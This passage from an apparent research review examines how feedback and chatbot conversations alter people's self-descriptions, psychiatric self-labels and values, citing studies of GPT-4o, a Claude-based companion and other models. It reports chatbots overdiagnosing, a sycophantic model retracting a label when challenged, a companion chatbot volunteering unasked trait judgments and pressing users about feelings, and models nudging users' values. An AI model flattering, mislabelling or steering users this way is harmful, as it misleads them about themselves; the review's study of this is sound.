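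Three people seemed to think that the meter could detect how they really felt, even when their words didn't show it. One had described mostly minor problems and some pleasant events, and thought the text alone should have produced a neutral or slightly negative reading. When the meter's reading was much more negative, the person pointed out that it had been an emotionally hard week instead of calling the reading an error.

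Some of this apparent accuracy was luck. If someone writes about a clearly good or bad week, a gauge that drifts up or down at random will end up on the right side about half the time. If the week was mixed, either direction fits part of it. Four of the 12 volunteers were acquaintances of the researchers, who changed the system between those early sessions. The other eight came from Reddit, so the ratings are weak evidence about people in general. The researchers measured what people thought of the meter, not whether their moods changed. Still, the experiment shows how a person can check a useless reading against their own experience and be satisfied with it.

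### When people reject a reading

People were harder to convince when a meter's score clearly differed from their own judgment. In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) built a meter that worked, but not very accurately. It scored words according to how well they had predicted mood in other people's diary entries, and was off by about 16 points out of 100 on average. It also handled negation poorly. One user complained that the meter had counted "thrilled" as very positive when they had written "I was not thrilled".

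Forty-one people used the meter online, after an earlier trial with 12 students. Those who saw only the overall gauge thought the meter was less accurate the further its reading was from their own view of what they had written, and this relationship was very strong (r = −0.90). It nearly disappeared (r = −0.18) among those who saw each word highlighted in a color that showed how the meter had scored it.

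Springer and Whittaker summarized both groups with one equation:

perceived accuracy = 6.99 − 1.74m − 1.41w + 1.06mw

Here m is the mismatch, or how far apart the user's and the meter's judgments of the writing were on a seven-point scale, and w is 1 if the user saw highlighted words and 0 if not. The equation gives these ratings:

| Mismatch | Gauge only | Gauge and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
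| 0 points | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 1 point | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 2 points | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 3 points | 1.8 | 3.5 |

Seeing how the meter worked exposed small errors and lowered people's opinion of it when it was right, but made them more forgiving when it was wrong. One user said it got several words wrong but did a good job on the whole. Users may be similarly forgiving of a chatbot that explains why they seem burnt out, since even those who disagree may feel that its conclusion had some basis.

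Firm self-knowledge also protects people in other settings. Dritsa and Houben cite research on exercise in which people with strong body awareness trusted their feelings over their device, which they used mainly to confirm what they already thought. People who are unsure how they feel have the least protection and are the most likely to want an outside opinion.

### Descriptions that fit almost anyone

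A description vague enough to fit nearly everybody can gain people's trust without contradicting or changing how they see themselves. In 1948, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and, a week later, handed them all the same written profile, which he had put together mostly from an astrology book. It told them that they wanted other people to like them, were critical of themselves, and were sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved. The students rated how well the profile described them, giving it an average of about 4.3 out of 5.

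Psychologists call this readiness to accept vague descriptions as personal the Barnum effect, after the showman P. T. Barnum. Most of the statements probably did apply to Forer's students. Their mistake was to take the profile's accuracy as evidence that the test worked.

In experiments in the 1970s, C. R. Snyder found that people thought the same horoscope fitted them better if they believed it was based on their exact date of birth. A 1985 review by D. H. Dickson and I. W. Kelly concluded that people accept flattering personality profiles more readily than unflattering ones, and profiles supposedly written for them more readily than general ones. A chatbot's remarks about a user are often flattering, and they always appear to be written for that user.

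A good example is GPT-5.3 Instant's remark that the San Francisco user tends to want things like authenticity and depth. Few people looking for a partner would say they want the opposite. The user may find the remark perceptive and then give more weight to a riskier claim, such as GPT-5.2's suggestion that they attract emotionally unavailable people.

Descriptions of illness can also change self-reports, because many symptoms are common among healthy people. In *Inform and do no harm*, the share of healthy participants who gave a middling or high rating to "I believe I have ADHD" rose from 28% to 58% after a workshop about the condition.

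People seem to judge predictions from AI much as they judge horoscopes. In 2024, Eunhae Lee and her colleagues at the MIT Media Lab gave 238 people invented predictions about their own behavior, attributed to AI, astrology or a personality test. People who found the astrological predictions more believable also tended to believe the ones attributed to AI. But a language model given months of someone's real messages may describe that person accurately. Springer and colleagues describe a program called KnowMe that wrote personality profiles from people's social media posts. Its users often deferred to it. One said, "At the end of the day, that's who the system says I am." Users also hesitated to correct it even when they disagreed.

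Researchers could easily test how much of a chatbot profile's appeal comes from the Barnum effect. They could use a model to generate a profile of each user, then show each user their own profile and a stranger's without saying which is which. If users rated the two about equally, their own profiles would contain nothing specific to them, even if the ratings were high.

### Altered symptom ratings

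The Association for Psychological Science's *Many Explanations for Why Patients Overreport Their Symptoms* describes an experiment in which students rated how often they had common symptoms, such as fatigue or trouble concentrating, on a five-point scale from "never" to "all the time." Researchers secretly raised two of the ratings by two points each, then interviewed the students about their answers. Sixty-three percent of the students did not notice. A week later, those who missed the changes rated the two altered symptoms higher than the others, while the students who had noticed were unaffected.

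In *Symptom self-reports are susceptible to misinformation*, Merckelbach, Dalsklev and colleagues raised one of each student's symptom ratings and lowered another. Of the 60 students, about 82% accepted the raised rating and 67% the lowered one. Some (27%) even made up reasons for the raised rating, explaining symptoms they had not reported. This resembles the misinformation effect, except that the false information is about how the person feels and seems to come from the person. Students may have accepted the raised rating more often because it is easier to persuade people that they have a symptom than that they don't. Another possible reason is that researchers can lower a rating only if the student has reported the symptom, and people may remember symptoms they have better than ones they don't.

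A student who accepts a raised rating in an interview might just be avoiding an argument. To reduce the pressure to agree, *Worsening of Self-Reported Symptoms Through Suggestive Feedback* replaced the interviewer with a bogus computer program that supposedly analyzed the ratings of 80 people. The program gave each person accurate feedback on four symptoms and inflated feedback on two. As the title indicates, symptom reports could still get worse. This makes politeness a less likely explanation, although people can also defer to a program, as Hollis's participants deferred to a sensor.

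The effect is smaller when the false information is subtle. In a second experiment by Merckelbach and colleagues, ratings of the targeted symptoms stayed about the same overall while ratings of other symptoms fell. Without those other symptoms for comparison, the researchers might have concluded that the false information had no effect.

People can miss a change to their answer even when they remember the original. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, people rated how much sympathy they felt and then saw altered versions of their ratings. Those who failed to notice could recall their original rating as well as those who noticed, and most recalled it fairly accurately. This suggests that people can often still recall their original judgment but may not do so unless someone asks. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, which used statements about remembered events,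 68% of answers moved toward the altered version after people had missed a change, while only 19% of unaltered answers changed at all.

### A sentence instead of a sensor

Some people thought the random meter could detect their real feelings, even though it was presented as working only from text. A chatbot also usually has only what the user typed. Knowing this should make users doubt it more readily than a sensor, which seems to detect something its wearer can't perceive, but the meter result suggests that some may still believe it.

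In the Hollis experiment, a sensor vibrated and the researchers told participants what the vibration meant. A chatbot offers such interpretations without a measurement. The experiment suggests that words can change how people describe their emotions, but no group received the words without the sensor, so participants may have believed the description only because it seemed to rest on a measurement. They were also working on a task while feeling an ambiguous bodily signal, whereas someone reading a chatbot's reply may have no such signal, like a racing heart, to interpret.

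*Emotionally Aware Moderation* (Su, Zierau and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people joined a simulated online discussion about abortion, some of them with a dashboard showing the emotional tone of their own or other people's comments. People with a dashboard became more aware of their emotions and wrote less hate speech, but they also expressed more anger, fear and sadness. The researchers call the effects modest. The dashboard may have made people feel worse or helped them name feelings they already had.

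Unlike a sensor, a chatbot can also tell users what they said. One that remembers earlier conversations might tell someone who wrote "a bit tired this week" that they mentioned being exhausted lately. This is close to the altered symptom ratings, because the chatbot presents the exaggeration as the user's own report. The students who noticed the change kept their original view, so a user who scrolls up and finds "a bit tired" has a good chance of doing the same.

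## How psychiatric labels change the way people see themselves

A user who says they are "a bit tired this week" is describing a feeling that will probably pass. If they come to accept the label "burnt out", which names a condition, they may also accept several other ideas that come with it.

### What a label adds

A label can suggest a cause. The World Health Organization attributes burnout to chronic stress at work, so a user who feels burnt out is likely to blame their job and may overlook other causes, such as a new baby or a vitamin deficiency. A label can also suggest a prognosis, since people expect burnout to last much longer than tiredness. And it puts the user in a group they have already heard about, perhaps through a colleague who burnt out and never returned to work.

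The word "manic" suggests bipolar disorder, which many people think of as lifelong. "Spiralling" implies that things will get worse, though it isn't the name of a disorder.

*Effects of diagnostic labels on perceptions of marginal cases of mental ill-health*, by Altmann, Fleischer and colleagues, reports two experiments with 261 and 684 people. Participants read about someone with mild problems who either had or hadn't been given a diagnostic label. Those who saw a label were more likely to think professional treatment was appropriate, and there was some evidence that they felt more empathy. But they also tended to think the person had less control over the problem and was less likely to recover.

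The cause people are given for their symptoms can affect how they see their future. *The psychological consequences of mental health awareness efforts*, a review by Foulkes, Winterburn and colleagues, describes an experiment in which people took a bogus biological test. Some were told that a chemical imbalance in the brain had caused their depressive symptoms, and others that they had no imbalance. The first group was more pessimistic about recovering and had more faith in drugs than in psychotherapy.

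### Whether labels cause illness

In *Being Mentally Ill* (1966), the sociologist Thomas Scheff argued that labels help create lasting mental illness. Many people behave strangely at some point, for example by hearing voices or crying for no obvious reason. Others usually ignore it or explain it away, and it passes, but sometimes they call it mental illness. Everyone has known since childhood how a "crazy" person is supposed to behave, and the labeled person, who is upset and therefore suggestible, may start to play that part. Doctors and relatives then reward them for admitting that they are ill, while employers turn them away when they try to return to normal life.

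Labels affect observers in the way Scheff's theory requires. *Label matters* describes an experiment in which students listened to a recorded conversation and rated one of the speakers. They rated the speaker as more disturbed if they had heard that professionals considered him or her "severely neurotic." This shows that a label changes how others see someone, but not that it makes the person ill.

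The sociologist Walter Gove objected in the 1970s that Scheff had cause and effect largely backward. In his view, most people who receive a psychiatric label are already seriously disturbed, and their families have often spent a long time denying it. He also argued that treatment helps many patients and that the stigma usually fades. According to *Beyond case vignettes*, researchers eventually concluded that Scheff's theory was too radical but that labels still have real effects.

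Bruce Link and his colleagues developed the best-known version of that view in the late 1980s. They accepted that labels don't directly produce mental disorders. They argued that people grow up learning that others look down on psychiatric patients. This belief has little effect on people until they become patients themselves. Then they expect rejection, and may hide their history, avoid other people or try to educate them. Patients who hide their history or avoid people can lose friends and jobs, which may make a relapse more likely.

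In 1987, Link reported that people with a psychiatric label who expected rejection were more demoralized and more likely to have lost income or be out of work. He found no such relationship among people without a label. This counts against the idea that gloominess explains both the expectation and the outcomes, because it should have done so in both groups. In 1997, he and colleagues reported on 84 men treated for both mental illness and addiction. After a year the men had far fewer symptoms, but stigma was still linked to depression, although Gove had expected stigma to fade.

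Scheff's process depends on other people treating the person differently, but usually nobody else hears a chatbot tell a user that they seem manic. Link's process can begin in private, because a user who already thinks manic people are unreliable now has to wonder whether that applies to them. The choice of label also matters. *Becoming the Denigrated Other* cites research suggesting that people look down on depression less than they used to, but that their view of mania has not improved.

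### When people label themselves

In *The Mental Illness Self-Labeling Model* (2025), Isaac Ahuvia and Link extended the theory to people who label themselves. They propose that someone who decides they have depression starts to apply their general beliefs about depression to themselves. If they think depressed people can't help how they feel, they may stop trying things that would help. Ahuvia and Link acknowledge that there is little research on this process.

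Existing studies mostly find that people who label themselves are worse off. In a 2024 study led by Ahuvia, American college students who said they had depression felt less control over it and catastrophized more than equally depressed students who didn't use the label. *Depression Self-Labeling Associated with Worse Outcomes*, published by Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, reports that they also viewed medication more favorably, but not therapy. The study can't show that the label caused these differences. Students who have been depressed for years may be more likely both to use the word and to feel helpless, even if their current symptoms are no worse.

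Lexi Harari, Sharon Oselin and Link avoided part of this problem by following 427 Texas sixth-graders for two years and repeatedly asking whether they had a mental illness. Mad in America's *Self-Labeling with Psychiatric Terminology May be Harmful for Youth* reports that students' self-esteem fell when they adopted the label and rose when they dropped it. But worsening symptoms may both lower a student's self-esteem and lead the student to adopt the label.

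People don't always adopt a psychiatric label, even when it comes from a professional. *Self-labeling and its effects among adolescents diagnosed with mental disorders* reports interviews with 54 American adolescents in treatment. Most either described their problems in everyday terms or weren't sure what was wrong with them. The minority who consistently used psychiatric terms reported more depression and more shame about being ill. If teenagers in treatment often don't adopt a clinician's label, many users will probably ignore one from a chatbot.

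People who are prejudiced against mental illness may be less likely to accept a psychiatric label. *The Relationship Between Mental Illness Stigma and Self-Labeling* (2022) found more prejudice among people who didn't consider themselves mentally ill, and more internalized stigma among those who did. A prejudiced user may therefore be less likely than others to believe a chatbot that calls them manic, but more hurt if they believe it.

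### Categories that change along with people

The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that people, unlike quarks, can know how others classify them and change as a result. Experts then have to revise the classification to fit the changed people, which can change people again. He called this a looping effect.

Hacking's main example was multiple personality. Psychiatrists rarely diagnosed it before the 1970s, when the book *Sybil* made one patient famous. Therapists began to look for the condition, and unhappy people learned what it was supposed to be like. Earlier patients typically had two or three personalities, but later ones often had more than a dozen. Experts changed their account of the disorder to match, and in 1994 American psychiatrists renamed it dissociative identity disorder. Hacking thought the diagnosis had shaped how patients expressed their suffering, not that they were faking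 or that the suffering was unreal. He also allowed that a condition such as autism could have a biological basis and still be subject to looping.

Chatbots could become part of such a loop because they are trained on what people write. If people start to call an ordinary bad week "burnout" online, models later trained on those posts may do the same when talking to users, some of whom will then write about their own burnout. In *Why Mental Health Awareness Can Harm*, Sandra and Inzlicht (2026) expect generative AI to amplify such processes, but nobody appears to have tested this.

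The psychologist Nick Haslam has documented a related change, which he calls concept creep. *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?* illustrates it with bullying. In the 1970s psychologists used the word for repeated, deliberate aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. It now also covers adults at work, and Haslam calls this spread to a different kind of situation horizontal creep. The word can also cover a single incident, a spread to something milder that he calls vertical creep.

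The evidence that psychiatric concepts are widening is mixed. The same study found that "anxiety" and "depression" increasingly appear alongside more severe words in both academic and everyday writing, possibly because people increasingly discuss them as illnesses. If people now used the terms for milder problems, the accompanying words should have become milder too. In 2020 Fabian Fabiano and Haslam also found no overall loosening of diagnostic criteria between the 1980 and 2013 editions of the American diagnostic manual, although the criteria for some conditions, including ADHD, had widened.

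Haslam and Tse (2024), in *Public awareness of mental illness*, argue that the public has become better at recognizing mental illness but may have become worse at recognizing its absence. Both can easily happen at once, because someone who calls every low mood depression will never miss a case but will often be wrong. Chatbots can make this mistake too. In Sankar and colleagues' study, the models treated a man's everyday troubles as symptoms.

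### Whether awareness inflates illness

In 2023 the psychologists Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews proposed that efforts to raise awareness of mental health are partly responsible for the rise in reported problems. They called this the prevalence inflation hypothesis. Some of the increase would be welcome, because it would come from people recognizing real illnesses they had overlooked. But other people would start to see mild distress as a disorder, and some of them would get worse as a result. For example, a student who decides that nerves before a party are an anxiety disorder might stay home, get less practice at talking to strangers, and be more nervous next time. *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression* describes a possible cycle in which higher reported rates prompt more campaigns, which then raise reported rates further.

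Experiments support the idea that information can lead people to adopt a psychiatric label, but there is much less support for the idea that the information makes them ill.

| What participants saw | Number of people | Effect on labels | Effect on reported symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A social media post presenting anxiety as common | 654 | More thought they might have an anxiety disorder | None found |
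| A broad definition of trauma | 293 | More rated a violent film clip as a trauma | None found |
| An article saying food addiction is real | 60 | More thought they had it | None found |
| A workshop on ADHD | 215 | More thought they might have it | None found |
| Charities' posts about mental health or anxiety | 271 and 611 | Broader idea of what counts as a disorder | Slightly more anxiety |

Foulkes and colleagues caution that some of these results may show only that people repeat what they have just read. For example, someone who learns that trauma means any upsetting event and then calls an upsetting film a trauma may only be applying the definition.

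The ADHD trial, *Inform and do no harm*, is harder to dismiss this way because its effect lasted. A week after the workshop, 52% of participants still gave a middling or high rating to "I believe I have ADHD," compared with 30% of those who had attended a workshop on sleep. The standardized effect was 0.80 immediately afterwards and 0.50 a week later. Only 6% of participants were suspicious about the study's purpose, which makes a demand effect less likely. However, a middling rating may mean "I'm not sure," so these people may not all have diagnosed themselves. The trial also included people who scored up to 17 on a screening test where 14 normally indicates a risk of ADHD, so a few may have had the condition.

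Some participants first heard a ten-minute talk explaining that expecting a disorder can make ordinary experiences look like symptoms. They later wrote about other possible causes of their own symptoms. The talk and writing together roughly halved the immediate effect, and a week later these participants did not differ reliably from the sleep group. A chatbot could do something similar by mentioning that most people have some signs of ADHD whenever it lists them.

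Foulkes and colleagues write that people with a less stable self-concept were more likely to diagnose themselves after the ADHD workshop. The trial's own report found no such difference, so it is unclear whether these people are at greater risk from a label.

The last row of the table comes from two experiments in *The impact of mental health-related social media posts* (2026). British adults aged 18 to 24 saw Instagram posts from either mental health charities or cycling charities. Those who saw the mental health posts reported more anxiety, both at that moment and in general. A few posts are unlikely to have made them more anxious in general, so they had probably started to describe themselves differently or guessed what the researchers expected.

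Foulkes and colleagues describe a trial with 12,166 students in 153 schools, in which lessons about mental health led to more emotional problems, such as anxiety and low mood, 9 to 12 months later. On average, though, mental health programs in schools have small, short-term benefits. Many combine information about disorders with exercises such as mindfulness, so when a program does harm, it is hard to tell whether the information caused it.

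Telling people something about themselves may be riskier than giving them general information. In the experiments with altered symptom ratings, people who received false feedback about their own symptoms later reported more of them, unlike most of the people in the table. A chatbot that explains burnout resembles the workshop, while one that tells a user "you seem burnt out" is closer to the false feedback.

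None of this shows how much of the rise in reported illness comes from awareness. *Mental health culture has not gone far enough*, an article on the sociology blog Cost of Living, cites British data on more than 29 million people, in which new cases of common mental disorders rose from 55.9 to 76.9 per 1,000 people a year between 2000 and 2019. Worse living conditions or a greater willingness to see a doctor could also explain such a rise. *Testing the diagnostic expansion hypothesis with a population-based survey* (2025) found that Australians who saw depression in descriptions of a fictional person were no more distressed than those who didn't. However, those who saw it in one of the descriptions reported more days when they couldn't carry on as usual.

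### What people gain from a label

A psychiatric label can be a relief. Someone who has always missed deadlines and thinks they are lazy may be glad to learn they have ADHD, because the diagnosis explains the problem without blaming them. *The experience of the self in Canadian youth living with anxiety* describes a review of how psychiatric diagnoses affect children and adolescents. Some felt devalued and cut off from other people, while others felt that people finally understood them and took their difficulties seriously.

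In 2013, Erlend Kvaale, Nick Haslam and William Gottdiener combined the results of experiments on biological explanations of psychological problems. The explanations led people to blame the sufferer less but to be more pessimistic about recovery. If a chatbot tells a user that they are burnt out, the user may likewise stop calling themselves weak but stop expecting to feel better soon.

Labels also help people get treatment. A doctor needs some idea of what is wrong to prescribe the right drug or therapy, and employers and universities often ask for a diagnosis before they make allowances. Awareness campaigns can prompt people to seek help. Foulkes and colleagues cite a Canadian study in which mental health visits by people aged 10 to 24 rose in the two months after a national campaign ran on Twitter. They also note that many people who diagnose themselves are right.

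Whether a label helps therefore depends on whether it is accurate and what happens next. Foulkes and colleagues imagine three women who each conclude from a campaign that they have depression. The first has it and gets treatment that works. The second also has it but can't get an appointment. The third is only going through a difficult time, and the label may make her feel less able to do anything about it.

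What people think a label means also affects how they see themselves. People were less likely to see mental health problems as permanent after reading posts that said symptoms can change and patients have some control over them. *Depression-Reframing* (2026) reports that people who had faced depression pursued their goals more successfully when they learned to see that experience as a sign of strength. If a chatbot has a good reason to mention depression, it could say in the same reply that most people recover from an episode.

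### A diagnosis and a passing word

To diagnose mania, a clinician normally has to establish that the person's mood and energy have been unusually high for about a week, that they have several other symptoms, and that these are seriously disrupting their life. The clinician also has to rule out causes such as drugs or an overactive thyroid. A chatbot may have only a dozen excited messages sent at two in the morning. It can ask questions, but it can't order a blood test or see that the user hasn't washed for days. PsyPost's *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions* reports that general-purpose models tend to diagnose too many disorders when they lack structured guidance from experts.

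Clinicians often fall short of this standard. A family doctor may have ten minutes with a patient they have never met, while a chatbot that remembers past conversations may have months of that patient's messages. It could detect that the patient has slept badly since March, which the doctor would learn only by asking.

A patient can ask a clinician which criteria they meet, or get a second opinion, though a diagnosis may be hard to remove from their records. Disagreeing with a chatbot is much easier, but the user learns less about whether the label fits. A sycophantic model may retract "you seem manic" as soon as the user objects, whether or not it was right. If it says the user is "spiralling", they can't use diagnostic criteria to show that it's wrong, because the term has no agreed criteria.

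A good clinician also sees the patient again and can change the diagnosis if the treatment fails or new symptoms appear. A chatbot usually doesn't follow up to check whether its remark was correct, so unless the user brings it up again, they may be left with the label and no treatment.

A clinician's diagnosis probably changes how people see themselves more than a chatbot's passing remark does, for better and for worse. But a chatbot's label offers few of the benefits of a diagnosis. It can't get anyone a prescription or time off work, though it can lead them to see someone who can. The harm that Link described can still occur, because it requires only that the user believe the label and think badly of the people it describes.

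### Self-diagnosis after talking to a chatbot

No published study appears to have followed people who diagnosed themselves after talking to a chatbot. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night*, analyzed Reddit posts by people who had discussed their mental health with ChatGPT. Some said it helped them understand their state of mind, and some worried that it validated them too readily. These posters may not be typical, and the posts can't show whether their conclusions about themselves were true. *A Conditional Companion* (2026) reports interviews with 20 people who used chatbots for support, but all said they already had a diagnosis.

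Clinicians have described something similar with the internet in general. In AAP's *Aussies self diagnosing mental health over the internet*, the psychologist Professor Newby says people now arrive at therapy having already diagnosed themselves, and sometimes argue with their doctor about it. Such accounts only cover people who go to therapy, so they miss anyone who accepts a chatbot's label and never tells a professional.

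To find out what chatbots contribute, researchers would have to ask users before the conversation, and again some months later, what they believe about themselves. They would also need a clinician to assess everyone who had adopted a label, because some of them would have the condition.

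## What a conversation with a chatbot does to self-concept and values

Altered questionnaires, random meters and workshops can all change how people describe themselves, but none involved a chatbot. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups measured how people saw themselves after real conversations with chatbots. Some asked about personality traits, some about values, and some about whether people thought they had behaved well.

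### Talking about oneself with GPT-4o

In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether people come to see themselves as more like the chatbot they talk to. Earlier research had found this convergence between two people, even in a single conversation. Ninety-two American adults completed the online experiment. They first rated how well each of 20 traits described them, from 0 to 100. Twelve of the traits were flattering, such as "cheerful" and "loyal," and eight were unflattering, such as "selfish" and "cranky."

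Everyone then chatted with GPT-4o for 5 to 15 minutes. The researchers randomly gave half of them a list of personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object. The other half got impersonal topics, such as why cats are popular on the internet. Afterwards everyone rated themselves again on the same traits.

The researchers measured GPT-4o's traits by giving it the same questionnaire 100 times and averaging its answers. Participants' average ratings of the chatbot closely matched these self-ratings (r = 0.95 across the 20 traits), although participants may partly have been describing what they expect of any AI. Whether a model has a personality in any deeper sense matters little here, since it can influence users only through how it comes across.

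The researchers then added up the gaps between each person's self-ratings and the model's:

D = |s₁ − a₁| + |s₂ − a₂| + … + |s₂₀ − a₂₀|

alignment = D before the chat − D after it

Here s is the person's rating of themselves on a trait, and a is the model's rating of itself. GPT-4o rated itself 13 on "cranky," so a person whose self-rating went from 40 to 35 moved 5 points closer to the model's.

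| Topics | Total gap before | Total gap after | Narrowing | Narrowing per trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 418.8 | 383.2 | 35.6 | 1.8 points |
| Impersonal | 454.5 | 438.4 | 16.1 | 0.8 points |

After a personal conversation, people's self-ratings were about 8% closer to the model's, a small effect (d = 0.22, compared with 0.09 in the impersonal group). Li and colleagues also report an effect of 0.51 for everyone combined, but that figure divides the average narrowing of the gap by how much the narrowing varied between people, so it shows a fairly consistent direction, not a large change. Between the two questionnaires, people's ratings moved by about 8 points per trait in one direction or the other, and most of that movement canceled out.

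People who exchanged more messages with the chatbot moved closer to it (r = 0.25). But participants could stop any time after the first five minutes, so people who got on well with the chatbot may have stayed longer. Those who moved closer also enjoyed the conversation more, but the researchers measured enjoyment only afterwards, so it is unclear which came first.

People in the personal group also became more alike, with the average gap between two of them shrinking by about 5%. The researchers treated the 1,035 pairs as independent, although each person appears in 45 of them, so this result is less certain than its tiny p-value suggests. When asked, 33 of the 46 people in the group said their view of themselves had stayed the same.

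### Other explanations for the shift

One possible explanation is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. Someone who rates themselves 95 for "cranky" on a bad morning will probably choose a lower number later, which brings them closer to the model. But other people will start unusually close to the model by chance and then drift away from it. In a group not selected for extreme scores, these movements should roughly cancel out.

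The average gap could still shrink if people answered more carefully the second time. The impersonal group provides a comparison, because its members also answered twice and chatted with GPT-4o in between. Their ratings moved by 0.8 points per trait, so practice and an ordinary chat together seem to account for about that much. The remaining change of about one point in the personal group needs a different explanation.

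The direct comparison between the personal and impersonal groups supports the conclusion that people moved further after talking about themselves (p = 0.026). Li and colleagues conclude that alignment occurred only in the personal group, which is too strong, because the impersonal group moved nearly half as far. That group's p-value was just under 0.05 before a correction for multiple comparisons, so the direct comparison is better evidence than whether each group's result reached significance separately.

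Demand effects are harder to rule out. People who have just spent ten minutes discussing their proudest accomplishment have more reason to think the researchers expect their self-image to change than people who have been discussing cats. They also wouldn't have to guess that the study was about resembling the chatbot, because GPT-4o describes itself so flatteringly that anyone who rated themselves slightly higher the second time would usually move closer to its description.

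The same is true of people who really did feel better. The personal topics included what people were most grateful for, their most treasured memory and the best gift they had ever received. Thinking about these things might make a person more cheerful and less cranky even if they wrote the answers in a diary.

On 16 of the 20 traits, the model rated itself more favorably than the average participant initially rated themselves, so both copying the model and feeling better about oneself would make self-ratings more favorable. The two explanations predict different changes only on the other four traits, where the average participant's initial self-rating was more favorable than the model's. The last four rows of this table show those traits, with averages for both groups combined.

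| Trait | GPT-4o | Participants before | Participants after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic | 79.7 | 60.6 | 65.7 |
| Cheerful | 78.5 | 60.8 | 63.6 |
| Cranky | 13.3 | 32.3 | 26.1 |
| Stingy | 9.5 | 35.4 | 29.3 |
| Loyal | 81.4 | 85.3 | 83.3 |
| Affectionate | 65.6 | 69.5 | 68.7 |
| Organized | 68.1 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Generous | 65.4 | 70.7 | 71.1 |

All four of these ratings should have fallen if people were copying the model, or risen if they were just feeling better about themselves. Two fell and two rose, none by more than two points, so the averages don't support either explanation. A better test would give the model different personalities. If people rated themselves as crankier after talking to a cranky chatbot, feeling better about themselves couldn't explain it. Li and colleagues used only GPT-4o's default manner, and suggest varying it in future work.

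The experiment also reveals little about what the chatbot said to people about themselves. The researchers searched the conversations for the names of the 20 traits and found them in only 13 of 1,919 turns, so GPT-4o rarely called anyone "generous" or "loyal" outright. But this search would miss indirect compliments such as "it sounds like you really show up for your friends." The shift could have come from these compliments, from the chatbot's general manner, or from what people themselves said.

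### A chatbot's portrait of its user

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) showed people an explicit description of themselves. Twenty people in their twenties, recruited through the researchers' own contacts, chatted for about three and a half weeks with "Day," a companion chatbot built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Day's instructions were to act as a good friend and bring up new topics, and did not mention values. Participants sent it an average of 159 messages each about things like work, friends and video games.

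Participants also completed a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz that measures 19 values, including achievement, tradition and security. They read 57 short descriptions of people, such as someone who thinks it is important to care for nature, and rated from 1 to 6 how much each one resembled them. An AI model then read each person's conversations and answered the questionnaire on their behalf.

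The model matched people's own scores exactly 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. Two random answers would match 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time, so the model had clearly learned something. Its advantage may be smaller than it looks, though, because real answers tend to cluster at "like me," which makes them easier to guess than random ones. Its scores for the 19 values correlated moderately with people's own, at about 0.58. It tended to overestimate how much people valued independence and underestimate how much they valued tradition.

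In an interview, participants saw two charts of their values without knowing which came from their own answers and which from the model's. Fifteen said the chart from their own answers described them better, and five chose the model's. If people couldn't tell the difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

The five had some good reasons. One realized that she had misread several questions. Another said that Korean respondents like her tend to choose answers in the middle, and that the model's answers were bolder. Their own answers were therefore an imperfect standard, so someone who changes their mind after seeing the model's version may be correcting a mistake.

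Other changes of mind are more worrying. One man had rated himself 5 out of 6 for caring about his country's security. The model gave him a 2, with the explanation that he didn't think about it, apparently because the subject had never come up in his chats. He agreed, saying "Wait, this one is really true." But few people discuss national security with a chatbot friend, even if they care about it, so his silence was weak evidence that he didn't. The explanation still sounded reasonable enough to make him doubt his own answer.

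Another man didn't give in when the model gave him a 2 for caring about nature, where he had given himself a 6. He thought it had missed an obvious clue in what he had said about meditation. In a later essay, *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026) write that some participants revised their understanding of themselves on the spot after reading the model's reasons, and that several noticed themselves doing it. The researchers didn't give the questionnaire again, so nobody knows how many people changed their view or whether the change lasted until the next day.

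Participants had agreed to look at a portrait of themselves, but Day also seems to have made unrequested remarks about users during ordinary chats. It told one user that they had "lost touch with" their own preferences after years of working out what other people wanted. It suggested that someone who had always supported others had "probably never learned how to celebrate" their own wins. Yun and colleagues print these messages as samples without the rest of the conversation, so the users may have invited them. Both go well beyond "you seem burnt out" because they describe a lasting trait and explain how the person came to have it. The researchers did not measure how such messages affected the people who received them.

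Some users found Day's interest in their feelings intrusive. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), a companion study of 22 people, reports that Day sometimes left participants feeling "pushed" by persistently asking how things had made them feel.

### Weighing a dilemma with a chatbot

A chatbot may also affect what users care about without saying anything about the users themselves. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults give written advice on three real dilemmas from Reddit. In one, the poster had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner was happy. After each dilemma, participants answered a different third of Schwartz's values questionnaire.

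Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma. Before advising on the second, 150 people discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed each model to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend anything or promote any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations and could not reply to it.

The researchers grouped the values into four families. Openness to change (O) and self-enhancement (E), which includes achievement and power, concern a person's own interests. Conservation (C), which includes security and tradition, and self-transcendence (T), or concern for other people and nature, concern relations with others. They subtracted each person's average rating from every score, so that people who simply agree with everything wouldn't appear to value everything more, and then calculated:

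personal focus = (4O + 3E) ÷ 7 − (5C + 5T) ÷ 10

The weights reflect how many questions measured each family. A positive score means someone put their own interests first, and a negative score means they put relations with others first.

All four groups started with slightly negative scores. After the second dilemma, the people who had chatted with a model moved toward personal focus. Their shift exceeded the change in the group that only read the summary by 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini, on a scale where single answers run from 1 to 6. These are small to medium effects (d = 0.37 to 0.51). Most of the shift came from higher ratings for self-enhancement. People's own success became relatively more important to them, though they did not report caring much less about others.

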